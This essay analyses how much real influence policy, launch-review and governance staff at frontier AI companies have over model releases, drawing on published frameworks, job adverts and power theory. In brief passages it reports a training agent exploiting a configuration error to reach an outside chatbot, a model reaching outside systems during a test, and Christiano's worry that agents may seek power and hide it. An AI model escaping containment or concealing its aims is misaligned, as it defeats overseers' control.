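# Judging how much influence a non-research safety job at an AI company really has

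## The jobs and the decisions they are meant to affect

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ researchers to study whether those models are safe. They also employ people to do safety work other than research. These people write the rules on what customers may do with a model, run the systems that catch rule-breakers, organise the checks before a launch, edit the safety reports and deal with governments. A non-research safety job is a job in policy, safeguards, governance, launch review or trust and safety (the industry's name for work against abuse of a product) whose main output is not research.

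Some people in these jobs can change what their company does, while others advise or record what someone else decided. The job title rarely shows which. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised August 2024), a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, counts designing and running a company's release policies among the jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk. It also warns that the impact of working at such a company is hard to assess, and that a wish to influence the company's decisions should probably not be a big reason for joining. The second warning is awkward for the jobs described here, because a launch reviewer who has no effect on launches produces little else.

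### The kinds of job

Usage policy staff write the rules for customers. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) is an advert, posted on 21 August 2026, for someone to "own and maintain" the company's policy on weapons other than chemical, biological and nuclear ones. The person decides what separates weapons development from legitimate engineering, builds tests of how far a model could help a weapons maker, works with engineers to turn the policy into guardrails and detection systems, and advises on hard cases. The job therefore carries real authority over the policy and how others apply it, but Anthropic does not mention any say over whether a model ships. A more senior post, Anthropic's *Head of Policy Design, Societal Harms*, is more closely involved in launches. Its holder settles severe and ambiguous cases in areas such as child safety and election integrity,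 and makes sure these concerns are represented "from training through launch".

Safeguards and enforcement staff apply the rules through automated filters, human review and procedures for urgent cases. OpenAI's advert for a *Program Manager, Critical Harm Operations* describes a team that turns policy into review standards, escalation paths and automated guardrails. Whoever sets a review standard probably decides in practice which borderline requests get through, even if they have no say in launches.

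Launch review is the internal process by which staff check a model or product before release. OpenAI posted a job in this area, *Program Manager, Safety*, on 13 May 2026. The job holder coordinates safety readiness across launches, tracks "risk tables, mitigations, monitoring plans, and decision points", runs incident management and applies lessons from past launches to later ones. The verbs OpenAI uses are coordinate, build, design and run. OpenAI mentions tracking decision points, but not making the decisions, or delaying or refusing a launch. Anthropic's *Product Policy Manager, Product Risk* is similar. The holder conducts safety reviews "to inform" launches and drafts recommendations. Anthropic also wants someone who can choose where to spend effort in "a high volume launch process", which suggests that not every launch gets the same scrutiny.

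Framework management is a close relative. A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the nonprofit, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that such documents tend to share a timetable for testing, conditions for halting development, some internal and external oversight, and a procedure for revision. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in Anthropic's *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy* the company describes the job of running it as "one of the most consequential program management roles" it has. The duties are these:

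- keep the record of which obligations each model triggers
- see reports on the model's risks through review to publication
- assemble the safeguards and security reviews before each launch, and confirm that the model meets the required standard
- take new versions of the policy through internal review and board approval

When something is missing, the job holder reports the gap "early enough to act on" it and brings in the policy's owners if a decision is needed, but does not make that decision. Anthropic also asks for calm judgment "when launch timelines and safety obligations collide", and for a person who can "hold a line on process while staying pragmatic". Candidates can tell from this wording to expect pressure, but not who prevails in such a conflict.

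Of the OpenAI jobs described here, *Research Program Manager, Governance* is the closest to the decision itself. The manager prepares assessments and recommendations for governance bodies and senior leaders, helps the chairs of those bodies frame the questions, escalates disagreements, and records each decision with its reasons, conditions and exceptions. The person who frames a committee's question can have considerable influence on the answer, but nothing in the advert gives the manager a vote.

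Safety reporting staff produce the public documents. A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model. Anthropic, in *Research Operations, External Artifacts*, describes one as covering capabilities, safety properties, test results and the reasoning behind the decision to deploy. The job holder coordinates dozens of contributors against the launch date and needs to "influence without direct authority". Under the same title, Anthropic has sought someone to run its risk reports, which explain why the company considers a model safe to deploy. Anthropic wants that person to push back "when a safety argument doesn't hold together". This could matter a lot if the objection comes before the decision and someone with power listens. OpenAI's equivalent is *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems*, which belongs to the safety team but appears under "Marketing" on the company's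 careers page. That may only be how the page is organized, but a candidate would do well to ask about it.

Public policy staff work on laws and the company's dealings with governments. A related communications job at Anthropic involves explaining to outsiders how the company governs itself and approaches its reporting duties. Such work mostly affects what the company says and supports in public, and affects what it builds only indirectly.

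Pay is a poor guide to authority among these jobs. Anthropic offers $260,000 to $310,000 for the system card job, which explicitly lacks authority, and $190,000 to $235,000 for managing the framework.

### From training to release

OpenAI has published enough about its process for readers to follow a model through it. The main source is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It exists alongside OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*.

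The first step is capability testing. Staff run evaluations whose scores serve as proxies for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in escaping human control. The harms in question are more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When a score passes a preset level, OpenAI also weighs attempts by human experts to draw out harmful behaviour, along with outside evaluations, before making what it calls a "holistic judgment" about whether the model has crossed a threshold. When it cannot rule this out, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed the threshold.

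A case from 2026 shows how quickly these assessments can change. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that, after tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Researchers do most of this work, but usage policy staff contribute if, like Anthropic's weapons specialist, they write the threat models on which the tests are based.

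Under the governance framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level unless further safeguards bring that risk down. Safeguards and enforcement staff help build and run these measures, and usage policy staff define what the measures should stop. People in jobs such as Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* get them in place for each launch, while launch review staff keep a list of what is still missing.

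Someone then has to argue in writing that the result is safe enough. Engineers in other dangerous industries call such a document a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its governance framework does require a written justification for accepting the risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Framework managers and safety reporting staff do much of their work at this step, and a careful editor has the best chance here of finding that a claim has no evidence behind it.

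The last steps before release are a recommendation, a decision and oversight. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends what safeguards a release needs. Company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Governance staff prepare the papers for these bodies, and people in most of the other jobs influence them only through what those papers contain.

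After release, enforcement staff take over much of the work. OpenAI uses automated detection, human review and investigations to find misuse, and has an incident plan that employees, users, regulators or the press can trigger. It also considers every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. The company thinks monitoring after launch may work better than testing beforehand for harmful manipulation, and its methods for assessing that risk are still at an early stage. For someone who joins to work on election interference, enforcement will therefore probably matter more than launch review, at least at OpenAI.

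This sequence emphasizes release, but in 2026 the emphasis began to shift to earlier stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, starts with containing models during research, then covers testing and monitoring them in internal use, and only then turns to customers. OpenAI had given its reason in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which says that developing and testing strong models internally carries growing risks. One of its models had reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of that type and adopted a rule that a process flagged by a security alert stops unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Someone whose safety job is tied only to the launch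 date now joins some of the most important decisions late.

### Other decisions within reach

How to use models inside the company is one of these decisions. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that come from a model getting around oversight, so how much internal use it covers depends largely on how staff interpret that phrase.

Another decision is how to word the framework, where small edits can matter a lot. Anthropic's (2026) version history has several examples. In May 2025 the company amended a footnote to widen an exception to one of its security standards. The exception had covered only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state, and the amendment extended it to sophisticated insiders in general. In April 2026 the company rewrote the definition of a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because readers had found that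 the old sentence could mean a doubling of either the overall rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity; the company meant the first. Later that month it gave the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Junior staff may well draft such changes. At OpenAI, the right to propose them formally belongs to the Safety Advisory Group, executives and a handful of named senior posts, and the legal department determines which updates are required. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after confirming that the risks have really changed and saying so publicly. Someone has to write the analysis for or against such an adjustment.

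Decisions about product features and customer rules are more routine, and the adverts describe more influence over them. Anthropic's product risk manager recommends safety measures for new features, and the duties of its *External Policy & Partnerships Manager, Safeguards* include maintaining the Usage Policy, which customers must follow. These decisions come up often and seldom reach the chief executive, so a mid-ranking employee may get more of them changed than of the few large ones.

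Public policy staff have the main responsibility for positions on legislation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, for example, calls on governments to require AI developers to secure the systems they control and to strengthen public bodies that test models before release. Such positions can later become duties for the company itself. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet legal requirements, and the framework requires it to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

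### What the candidate cannot see

The employer's managers know how launch decisions are made, including who attended the last difficult meeting, whether anyone objected, and what happened next. An applicant mostly sees a job advert, a recruiter's account, and the frameworks and system cards the company chose to publish. All of these come from the company trying to fill the job.

The adverts are weak evidence of whether a job carries the power to delay or block a release. None of those described above mentions that power, but companies do not usually set out decision rights in a job advert, and words like "own", "drive" and "critical" do not settle the question. The frameworks are better on formal procedure but contain little about how often leaders reject a recommendation. They also go out of date. Anthropic put three versions of its policy into effect between February and April 2026, and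 OpenAI was preparing a new Preparedness Framework in August. Former staff could fill some of the gaps, but they have not always been free to talk. According to 80,000 Hours, until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or even acknowledge that the agreements existed.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a team even exists. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July. Constantin (2026) noted in an update to her report, *OpenAI preparedness team*, that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. The company's governance framework names a Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it, but the title does not show how many people work under that person or what they are still allowed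 to decide.

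## What it means for a job to have leverage

A job has leverage to the extent that the person in it changes company decisions, compared with whoever would otherwise hold the job. A candidate who knew exactly what OpenAI's Head of Preparedness has the authority to decide would still not know how much leverage the job has, because the company's leaders might have made the same decisions with someone else in the post, or with no one in it.

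This adapts a definition from political science, given in Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not do otherwise. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would credit him with power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers if he sends them left or right at a junction where most would have gone straight on.

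Dahl then measures the amount of A's power as M = p1 − p2, where p1 is the probability that B does something if A acts and p2 is the probability that B does it if A does nothing. In his example, the Senate votes for a tax rise with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for one on television and 0.1 if not, so M is 0.3. If the two probabilities are equal, A has no power. M is negative if A's action makes B less likely to do it, as when a father's requests to mow the lawn reliably lead his son to go swimming instead. This can happen in safety work too. 80,000 Hours warns that employees who argue badly about catastrophic risk may convince colleagues that the case for caution is weak.

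### Authority, access, visibility and workload

Candidates can easily mistake four other things for leverage. One is formal authority, which a company might call a decision right. This is the right to be consulted, to recommend, to block a decision until a senior person rules, or to veto it. Dahl would call this a base of power, a resource that does nothing until someone uses it. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, add that a threat works only if the other side believes it and minds the consequences. A safety lead with a written right to block a launch may never use it if they expect to be overruled on appeal and lose some goodwill.

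A job needs access to decision-makers to have leverage, but access is not enough. Dahl requires some connection between two people, A and B, and also requires that A try to influence B before B responds. A policy manager who joins the launch meeting after the leaders have decided does not meet the second requirement, however senior the other people in the meeting are.

The person who visibly makes a decision may not be the one who influenced it most. Dahl describes a corporation whose president announces each new policy and gets immediate compliance from the top officials. Investigation then reveals that the head of sales had suggested every one of those policies to the president. Likewise, an AI company executive who announces a delay may be acting on a memo by someone who is never named.

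A reviewer who signs off 200 launches a year has a heavy workload but no influence over those launches if they would all have gone out in the same form anyway. Robert Dahl's "The Concept of Power" gives a similar example, in which he stands on a street corner and "commands" drivers to keep to the right, as they would have done without him.

Bachrach and Baratz use "authority" only for cases where people comply because a request seems reasonable by their own values, and they count this as the opposite of power. Much good safety work probably happens this way: a reviewer explains a risk that the product manager had not thought of, and the manager adds a safeguard. Dahl deliberately groups power, influence and authority together. His broader usage seems better for judging a job, because the safeguard is equally useful whether the manager gave in or agreed.

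### Counting changed decisions

A simple formula puts these pieces together:

> decisions changed per year = decisions in scope × chance of seeing them in time × chance of a serious concern × (chance you change the outcome − chance the next-best hire would)

Suppose a launch reviewer has ten launches a year in scope and hears about 60% of them while the plans can still change. Half of those raise a serious concern. When the reviewer presses one, it changes the outcome about a third of the time, and the next-best candidate would manage one time in five. These are made-up numbers, but they give a feel for the size of the answer:

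> 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 × (0.33 − 0.20) = 0.39

That is about two changed decisions every five years. The job would seem more influential to the reviewer, who would see themselves change roughly one decision a year (3 × 0.33 = 0.99). They would be right about each case, but the next-best hire would also have changed 0.60 a year.

The last term is the difference between two of Dahl's measures. Suppose leaders would fix a serious problem 10% of the time unprompted, 43% of the time if this reviewer pressed them, and 30% of the time if the other candidate did. Then M is 0.33 for the reviewer and 0.20 for the other candidate. The difference is 0.13, and the unprompted 10% cancels out. So a candidate only needs to know what the company would do without a reviewer if the post might stay empty.

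Because the terms multiply, one very low number makes the product low even if the others are high. If the same reviewer heard about only 5% of launches in time, they would change one decision in about thirty years.

The formula also assumes that the next-best hire would hear about the same launches, but some people are much better than others at getting early news from engineers. If the reviewer learns of 60% of launches in time and the alternative candidate would learn of 40%, the calculation becomes 10 × 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.33 − 0.4 × 0.20), or 0.59 a year, about 50% more than before. Candidates who think of influence mainly as persuasion may underrate the value of hearing about launches early.

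### Why decisions need weights

For comparison, consider someone who drafts the company's frontier safety framework. A major revision comes up every eighteen months, or 0.67 times a year, and the drafter always sees it in time. The other numbers stay the same to keep the comparison simple.

| | Launch reviewer | Framework drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in scope per year | 10 | 0.67 |
| Chance of seeing them in time | 0.6 | 1 |
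| Chance of a serious concern | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advantage over next-best hire | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Decisions changed per year | 0.39 | 0.04 |

If every decision counts equally, the reviewer has nine times the drafter's leverage. But a launch review affects one product, while a sentence defining a danger threshold applies to every later model until someone rewrites it. If one framework decision matters as much as twenty launch decisions, the drafter has more leverage, 0.87 to 0.39. A measure of leverage therefore has to weight each decision by its importance, because an unweighted count favours whichever job handles more decisions.

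In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move to Anthropic to help design the character and "constitution" of its Claude models. A job built around one such document could matter more than most launch reviews, even if the person doing it went years without making a decision that could be counted.

Deciding how much each dimension of power should count is harder than combining the dimensions once that is decided. Bachrach and Baratz distinguish the scope of power (the range of matters it covers) from its weight (how strongly it affects them) and its domain (how many people it reaches). Their example is the chairman of the tax-writing committee in the US House of Representatives, who has immense power over fiscal affairs but little over anything else. Dahl doubted that anyone could combine such dimensions on a single scale. He could get ten students to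 turn up for a Friday exam, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He could see only arbitrary ways to decide whether he or the police had more power.

A candidate comparing two offers has to make that judgment anyway, but can make it easier by working backwards from the point where the jobs are equal. In the example, they are equal when a framework decision is worth nine launch decisions, so the candidate only has to decide whether the true figure is above or below nine. If it could plausibly be three or thirty, the formula cannot rank the jobs, and the candidate should choose on other grounds.

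### Hard cases

**An unused veto.** Suppose a safety lead can veto launches but hasn't done so in three years. Product teams may be ignoring risks that the lead should be catching, or they may be fixing everything the lead would object to before they submit a plan. Bachrach and Baratz discuss the second possibility using the political scientist Carl Friedrich's term "rule of anticipated reactions", which means that people adjust their proposals to what they expect others to accept.

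In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) looked at a citizens' commission in New Haven that neither started nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals. Dahl, who had studied the city, took this as evidence that the commission was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might equally have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would dislike. Dahl himself had noted the mayor's skill in estimating what the commission would support.

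Earlier drafts of launch plans might settle which reading is right, if they show that teams added tests or dropped features because they expected objections. A count of vetoes cannot settle it, but even one past veto would help by showing that the threat is real.

Even if the veto works, much of its influence comes from the post rather than the person holding it. The next-best hire would have had the same veto, and teams would have planned around them too. The holder has personal leverage only if teams expect something different from them, for example because they are known to read the test results closely. A holder who always gives way may even weaken the post because, as Bachrach and Baratz point out, threats that nobody ever carries out lose their force.

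An adviser whom leaders always agree with may have no influence over them. In Bachrach and Baratz's view, a president who sends Congress only bills that a majority already likes does not have power over Congress, even if every bill passes. Dahl called a similar difficulty the problem of the chameleon. He and two colleagues tried to rank 34 senators by influence, using their votes, but a senator with no views who guessed how the majority would vote and voted the same way would have come out on top.

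Suppose two advisers each make twenty recommendations. Leaders accept nineteen of the first adviser's, but would have done eighteen of those anyway. They accept eight of the second adviser's, and would have done two of those anyway. The first adviser changed one outcome with a 95% acceptance rate, while the second changed six with a 40% rate.

An agreeable adviser may simply share the leaders' opinions rather than be timid. Some theorists who model politics as interaction among strategic actors hold that distinguishing power from luck is very important for judging who has power, a claim Lukes (2012) examines in *power and luck*. An adviser who gets what they want because leaders already wanted it is lucky in this sense, and may stop getting it when commercial pressure rises.

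A high acceptance rate is not necessarily a bad sign. 80,000 Hours advises employees to pick their battles, and thinks criticism is usually taken more seriously when it comes from a high performer. An adviser could spend two years on easy recommendations and then win the one argument that matters. A candidate should look for at least one case where the adviser asked leaders to make a significant sacrifice and they did. Dahl lacked this kind of evidence for the Senate because nobody had systematically recorded senators' positions before each vote. A company that keeps dated recommendations alongside its final decisions would have better data than he did.

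*Two Faces of Power* also describes a kind of power that keeps questions from coming up. People sustain values and procedures that confine discussion to safe subjects, so no one has to win a vote. A 1963 paper by the same authors retells a study of a small American town whose school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet because they knew the town's rural values and its custom of deciding everything unanimously.

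An AI company's launch committee could accept every safety recommendation on filters and monitoring but never consider whether to train the next model. A safety manager on that committee would score well on the formula, because "decisions in scope" includes only what the committee discusses.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the idea of a "nondecision" explains nothing that ordinary analysis of decisions could not. He also thought it confused deliberate, covert control with general bias in how a community operates. His objection has some force for a candidate, because it is very hard to investigate a discussion that did not happen. But the two sides agree on more than it seems. Bachrach and Baratz thought an observer could identify the suppressed issue and the forces holding it back, even though the nondecision itself is invisible. And if Debnam is right, setting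 the agenda is a decision like any other and can be added to the formula. The candidate can list the choices a company makes about a model, from training it to withdrawing it, and ask where staff discuss each one and who can put it on the agenda. Someone may have more leverage by getting a new question discussed than by winning half the arguments on the old ones.

Better safety tests add little protection if the concerns they reveal rarely change decisions. Suppose a safety manager improves the company's tests, so that staff recognise a serious concern in 80% of the launches they see in time instead of 50%. Assume the next-best hire would have been equally persuasive but would not have made this improvement. If concerns change outcomes 20% of the time, the better tests change 10 × 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.5) × 0.20, or 0.36, more decisions a year. If concerns change outcomes 2% of the time, the increase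 is only 0.036.

A job can produce excellent measurements and have almost no leverage. It might still do good if regulators or other companies use the results, or if later management acts on them. A candidate who wants to make this year's products safer should treat that possible benefit as a separate reason for taking the job.

### The next-best hire

Of the parts of the formula, people know least about what the other candidate would have done. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their time and money, defines career replaceability as how much a role's impact would vary if the next most likely candidate held it. 80,000 Hours helped popularise the idea with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Since someone else would probably have taken the job, the surgeon's true impact is smaller than 100 lives.

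The organisation later thought it had overdone this. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for having sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and worried that this had put people off useful jobs. The argument shows only that true impact is less than it looks. How much less is very hard to know, for several reasons:

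- The employer may fail to hire anyone else at the same salary.
- The top candidate may be much better than the runner-up.
- The runner-up is now free to do something useful elsewhere.

The first two of these fit into the formula. If there were a 30% chance that the reviewer's post would stay empty, the expected contribution of a replacement would fall from 0.20 to 0.14, and the reviewer's leverage would rise from 0.39 to 0.57. If the post would certainly stay empty, the reviewer's leverage would be the full 0.99. The formula leaves out the runner-up's work elsewhere because it covers only one company's decisions, but someone choosing a career should care about that work.

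In its guide to AI companies, 80,000 Hours similarly argues that an offer is some evidence that the person would do the work better than the next hire, that high salaries suggest a shortage of talent, and that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. It adds that safety roles can be very hard to fill.

These points are persuasive about skill, but less so about willingness to object. An employer picks the best candidate by its own standards, which for a launch review job probably include speed, organisation and getting on with product teams. The person who scores highest on these may not be the one most likely to press an unwelcome concern. Coming first in the hiring round is therefore weak evidence of how likely someone is to object, which matters most here.

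Replaceability is also difficult to leave out, as 80,000 Hours suggests doing, when a job's whole output is changed decisions. With the reviewer's other numbers fixed, leverage is 0.69 a year if the next-best hire would succeed 10% of the time, and 0.09 if they would succeed 30% of the time. If they would succeed 40% of the time, leverage is negative, and the company would make safer decisions if the candidate turned the job down. The 2015 article accepts this possibility in principle, and suggests asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire you. The answer would show whether the post might stay empty, but not how often the next-best hire would succeed, so it is more honest to estimate leverage as a range than as a single figure.

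80,000 Hours also rejects the argument that a harmful job is acceptable because someone else would do it anyway. It notes that most non-consequentialist moral theories, which do not judge acts by their results alone, forbid harming a person even if the harm would happen regardless.

### Is influence a good reason to join?

80,000 Hours gives its warning against joining mainly for influence in a narrow context, at the end of a passage about employees acting as part of the organisation's "conscience" by complaining internally, blowing the whistle or resigning. It expects that in many cases this would make no difference or could backfire. It thinks influence "can be a bonus" for people who also plan to do good in other ways.

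The guide suggests spending almost all of one's working time on doing the job well. This seems right for an engineer who secures model weights or a researcher with a good project, because their output does not depend on winning arguments. The same is true of some non-research safety staff. An enforcement manager who improves the filters on a chatbot has made the chatbot safer even if no executive ever listens to them.

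80,000 Hours' advice cannot apply in the same way to launch reviewers, framework managers or the staff who prepare papers for governance bodies. Taken literally, it would mean that people should avoid these jobs unless they had another reason to take them, but the same guide recommends some of them. 80,000 Hours was probably warning against relying on influence that does not come with the job.

The guide's reasons for doubt still apply to jobs with "safety" in the title. It describes strong commercial pressure on all these companies to develop powerful AI quickly, and colleagues hired partly because they believe in the company's decisions. 80,000 Hours also thinks acting as the organisation's conscience works best in smaller companies, and the leading developers are no longer small. It revised the guide in 2024 because events over the previous year had made it more worried about people working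 at these companies.

If a job can improve safety only by changing decisions, influence has to be the main reason to take it, so a candidate should want good evidence that the job has some. Without that evidence, the remaining reasons are mostly pay and career capital, the skills and connections that help in later jobs. Those can justify taking the job, particularly early in a career, but they would also justify many jobs unrelated to safety.

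## Written authority to delay or stop a launch

Written authority is the easiest evidence of influence to check, because companies publish some of it. Their frontier safety frameworks name the committees and senior posts that deal with a dangerous model and set out what each may do. Most non-research safety jobs are a few levels below these. A launch reviewer has to raise a concern through the levels above, and how far it gets depends partly on what the people at each level are authorized to do with it.

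### Five decision rights

From weakest to strongest, a person may have the right to be informed of a decision, to be consulted about it, to recommend an answer, to block it until someone senior rules, or to veto it. A candidate can test any of these rights by asking who can override it, whether that person must write down why, and who finds out about the override.

A right to be informed doesn't let its holder block a launch, so no one needs to override them to go ahead. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic formalised a requirement to brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly. A briefing still matters if it comes before the decision and the recipient can act on it. The trustees can act because they help choose the board, while a policy manager who gets a copy of the launch announcement usually has no way to affect the decision.

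The strength of a consultation rule depends heavily on its verb. Under its governance framework, OpenAI "may solicit" outside experts' views when it assesses risks or safeguards, so leaving out an expert who is likely to object would not break the rule. If the word were "must", staff could at least point to a breach, though leaders could still listen to the expert and ignore the advice.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which company leaders can reject. The group's recommendations are one input to the written justification that the governance framework requires, but the framework does not require that document to record a rejection. Whether an override is recorded in writing may therefore depend on internal habits, such as the decision records that OpenAI's governance program manager keeps.

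A right to block a launch changes what happens if nobody acts. Suppose a reviewer finds a serious problem on Thursday and the launch is on Monday. If the reviewer can only recommend a delay, the product ships unless an executive reads the reviewer's memo in time and agrees. If the reviewer can block the launch, it waits until the executive has read the memo. Suppose, to use invented figures, that executives would agree with 40% of such memos but get to only half of them before Monday. Then a right to recommend would stop 20% of these launches and a right to block would stop 40%, even though the executives' opinions are the same in both cases.

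OpenAI has published a rule of this kind for training and testing, the 30-minute rule on security alerts, and in August 2026 it specified who applies it. When the monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can conclusively establish that the alert is false. Because staff do not have to prove that anything dangerous is happening, this is a stronger right than most reviewers have over a launch.

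An incident the following month suggests that staff may struggle to follow the rule. On 20 September, an AI agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and people began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. If the alert fell under the 30-minute rule, staff missed the limit by a wide margin.

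Nobody can override a veto directly, but a company can replace the person who holds it or rewrite the rule that created it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, safety bodies' strongest rights seem to cover narrow matters. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations on launches, but it decides whether to publish an incident when staff disagree about disclosing it. Anthropic's Trust can reject a proposed outside reviewer of a risk report, but the company's published version history lists no Trust vote on launches.

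### Who decides at OpenAI

The current Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) still treated it as current in October 2026, when it reported the resignation of David Robinson, who led the drafting of the framework.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group uses two staff reports, one on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards, to advise leadership on whether the model meets the company's standard of "safe enough to deploy". Leadership then decides, with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee.

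The framework also limits what leaders may do, at least on paper. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, the company must have such safeguards during development too, regardless of its release plans. Leaders decide what counts as sufficient. An enforcement manager who can show that a filter fails has a good argument under these rules, but someone who only thinks the company accepts too much risk can cite little in the text.

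The board committee's power is less clear. The framework gives it oversight, but *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, reports that it has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models. These descriptions could both be accurate if leaders make the decision and the committee can reverse it. The difference matters when the committee does nothing, because inaction stops a launch only if the launch needs the committee's consent. Anyone applying to prepare papers for the committee should ask whether launches need its consent, how long before a launch the papers arrive, and whether the committee has ever sent a model back.

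OpenAI has a second board with a safety role, at OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the company's most capable models in the European Union. Under the OpenAI governance framework, the Irish directors oversee severe risks for EU purposes and, like the Safety and Security Committee, see material changes to the framework. The framework does not specify whether they could delay or stop a European launch that leaders in San Francisco had approved.

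#### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with unusually pessimistic public views, announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and would serve on the Safety and Security Committee (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). While working at OpenAI, he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models on people's judgments of their output. He left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center.

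Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and described these numbers as subjective. His main worries were that AI systems may soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress so much that safety work falls behind, and that training AI agents to get as much reward as possible could lead them to seek power and hide what they are doing. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined OpenAI because he believed it could reduce the risk significantly if it did what the situation required.

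He said the move was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked outsiders to judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". So a candidate should not treat his presence on the board as evidence that the company is safe to join.

The appointment gave the committee no new power, but it may change how the committee uses the power it has. Based on his published estimates, Christiano would probably object to some things a typical director would let through. He is also better able than most directors to follow a technical dispute. If executives expect him to ask why they rejected a recommendation, they may reject fewer, which would help the staff who write them. But he has only one seat, and he depends on the company for much of what he knows. His stated views are a reason to expect more scrutiny, but seeing the committee reverse a decision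 would be much better evidence.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The company describes its governance commitments as similar to those in the previous policy, which included keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer. The first version of the policy promised to appoint one, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

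The officer's title suggests more power than most safety staff have, but a candidate needs to know what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree about a launch. The officer can block the launch if it must then wait for the board, but can only recommend a delay if the chief executive has the final say. Someone applying for the program manager job that runs the policy should ask about this directly, because the program manager reports missing safeguards to the policy's owners but doesn't rule on them, so the job's influence depends on theirs.

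The board approves new versions of the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a growing role in checking the company's reasoning. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, it has been able to request an external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the risks of its models and argues that the benefits justify them. A critical review could embarrass the company and influence its next decision, but the power to request one does not let the Trust stop a launch.

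The Trust's strongest power is indirect. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a forum post from the time of the first policy, describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who were to elect a majority of the board within four years. A commenter on the post argued that the board of a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal purpose beyond profit, could dismiss the chief executive and win in court even if it expected shareholders to lose heavily, provided it had considered their interests through a reasonable process. The same commenter doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice. Both claims could be right, because replacing directors so that they might replace the chief executive is a drastic response to a disagreement about one model, and the launch would usually happen first.

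#### Deciding whether the rule applies

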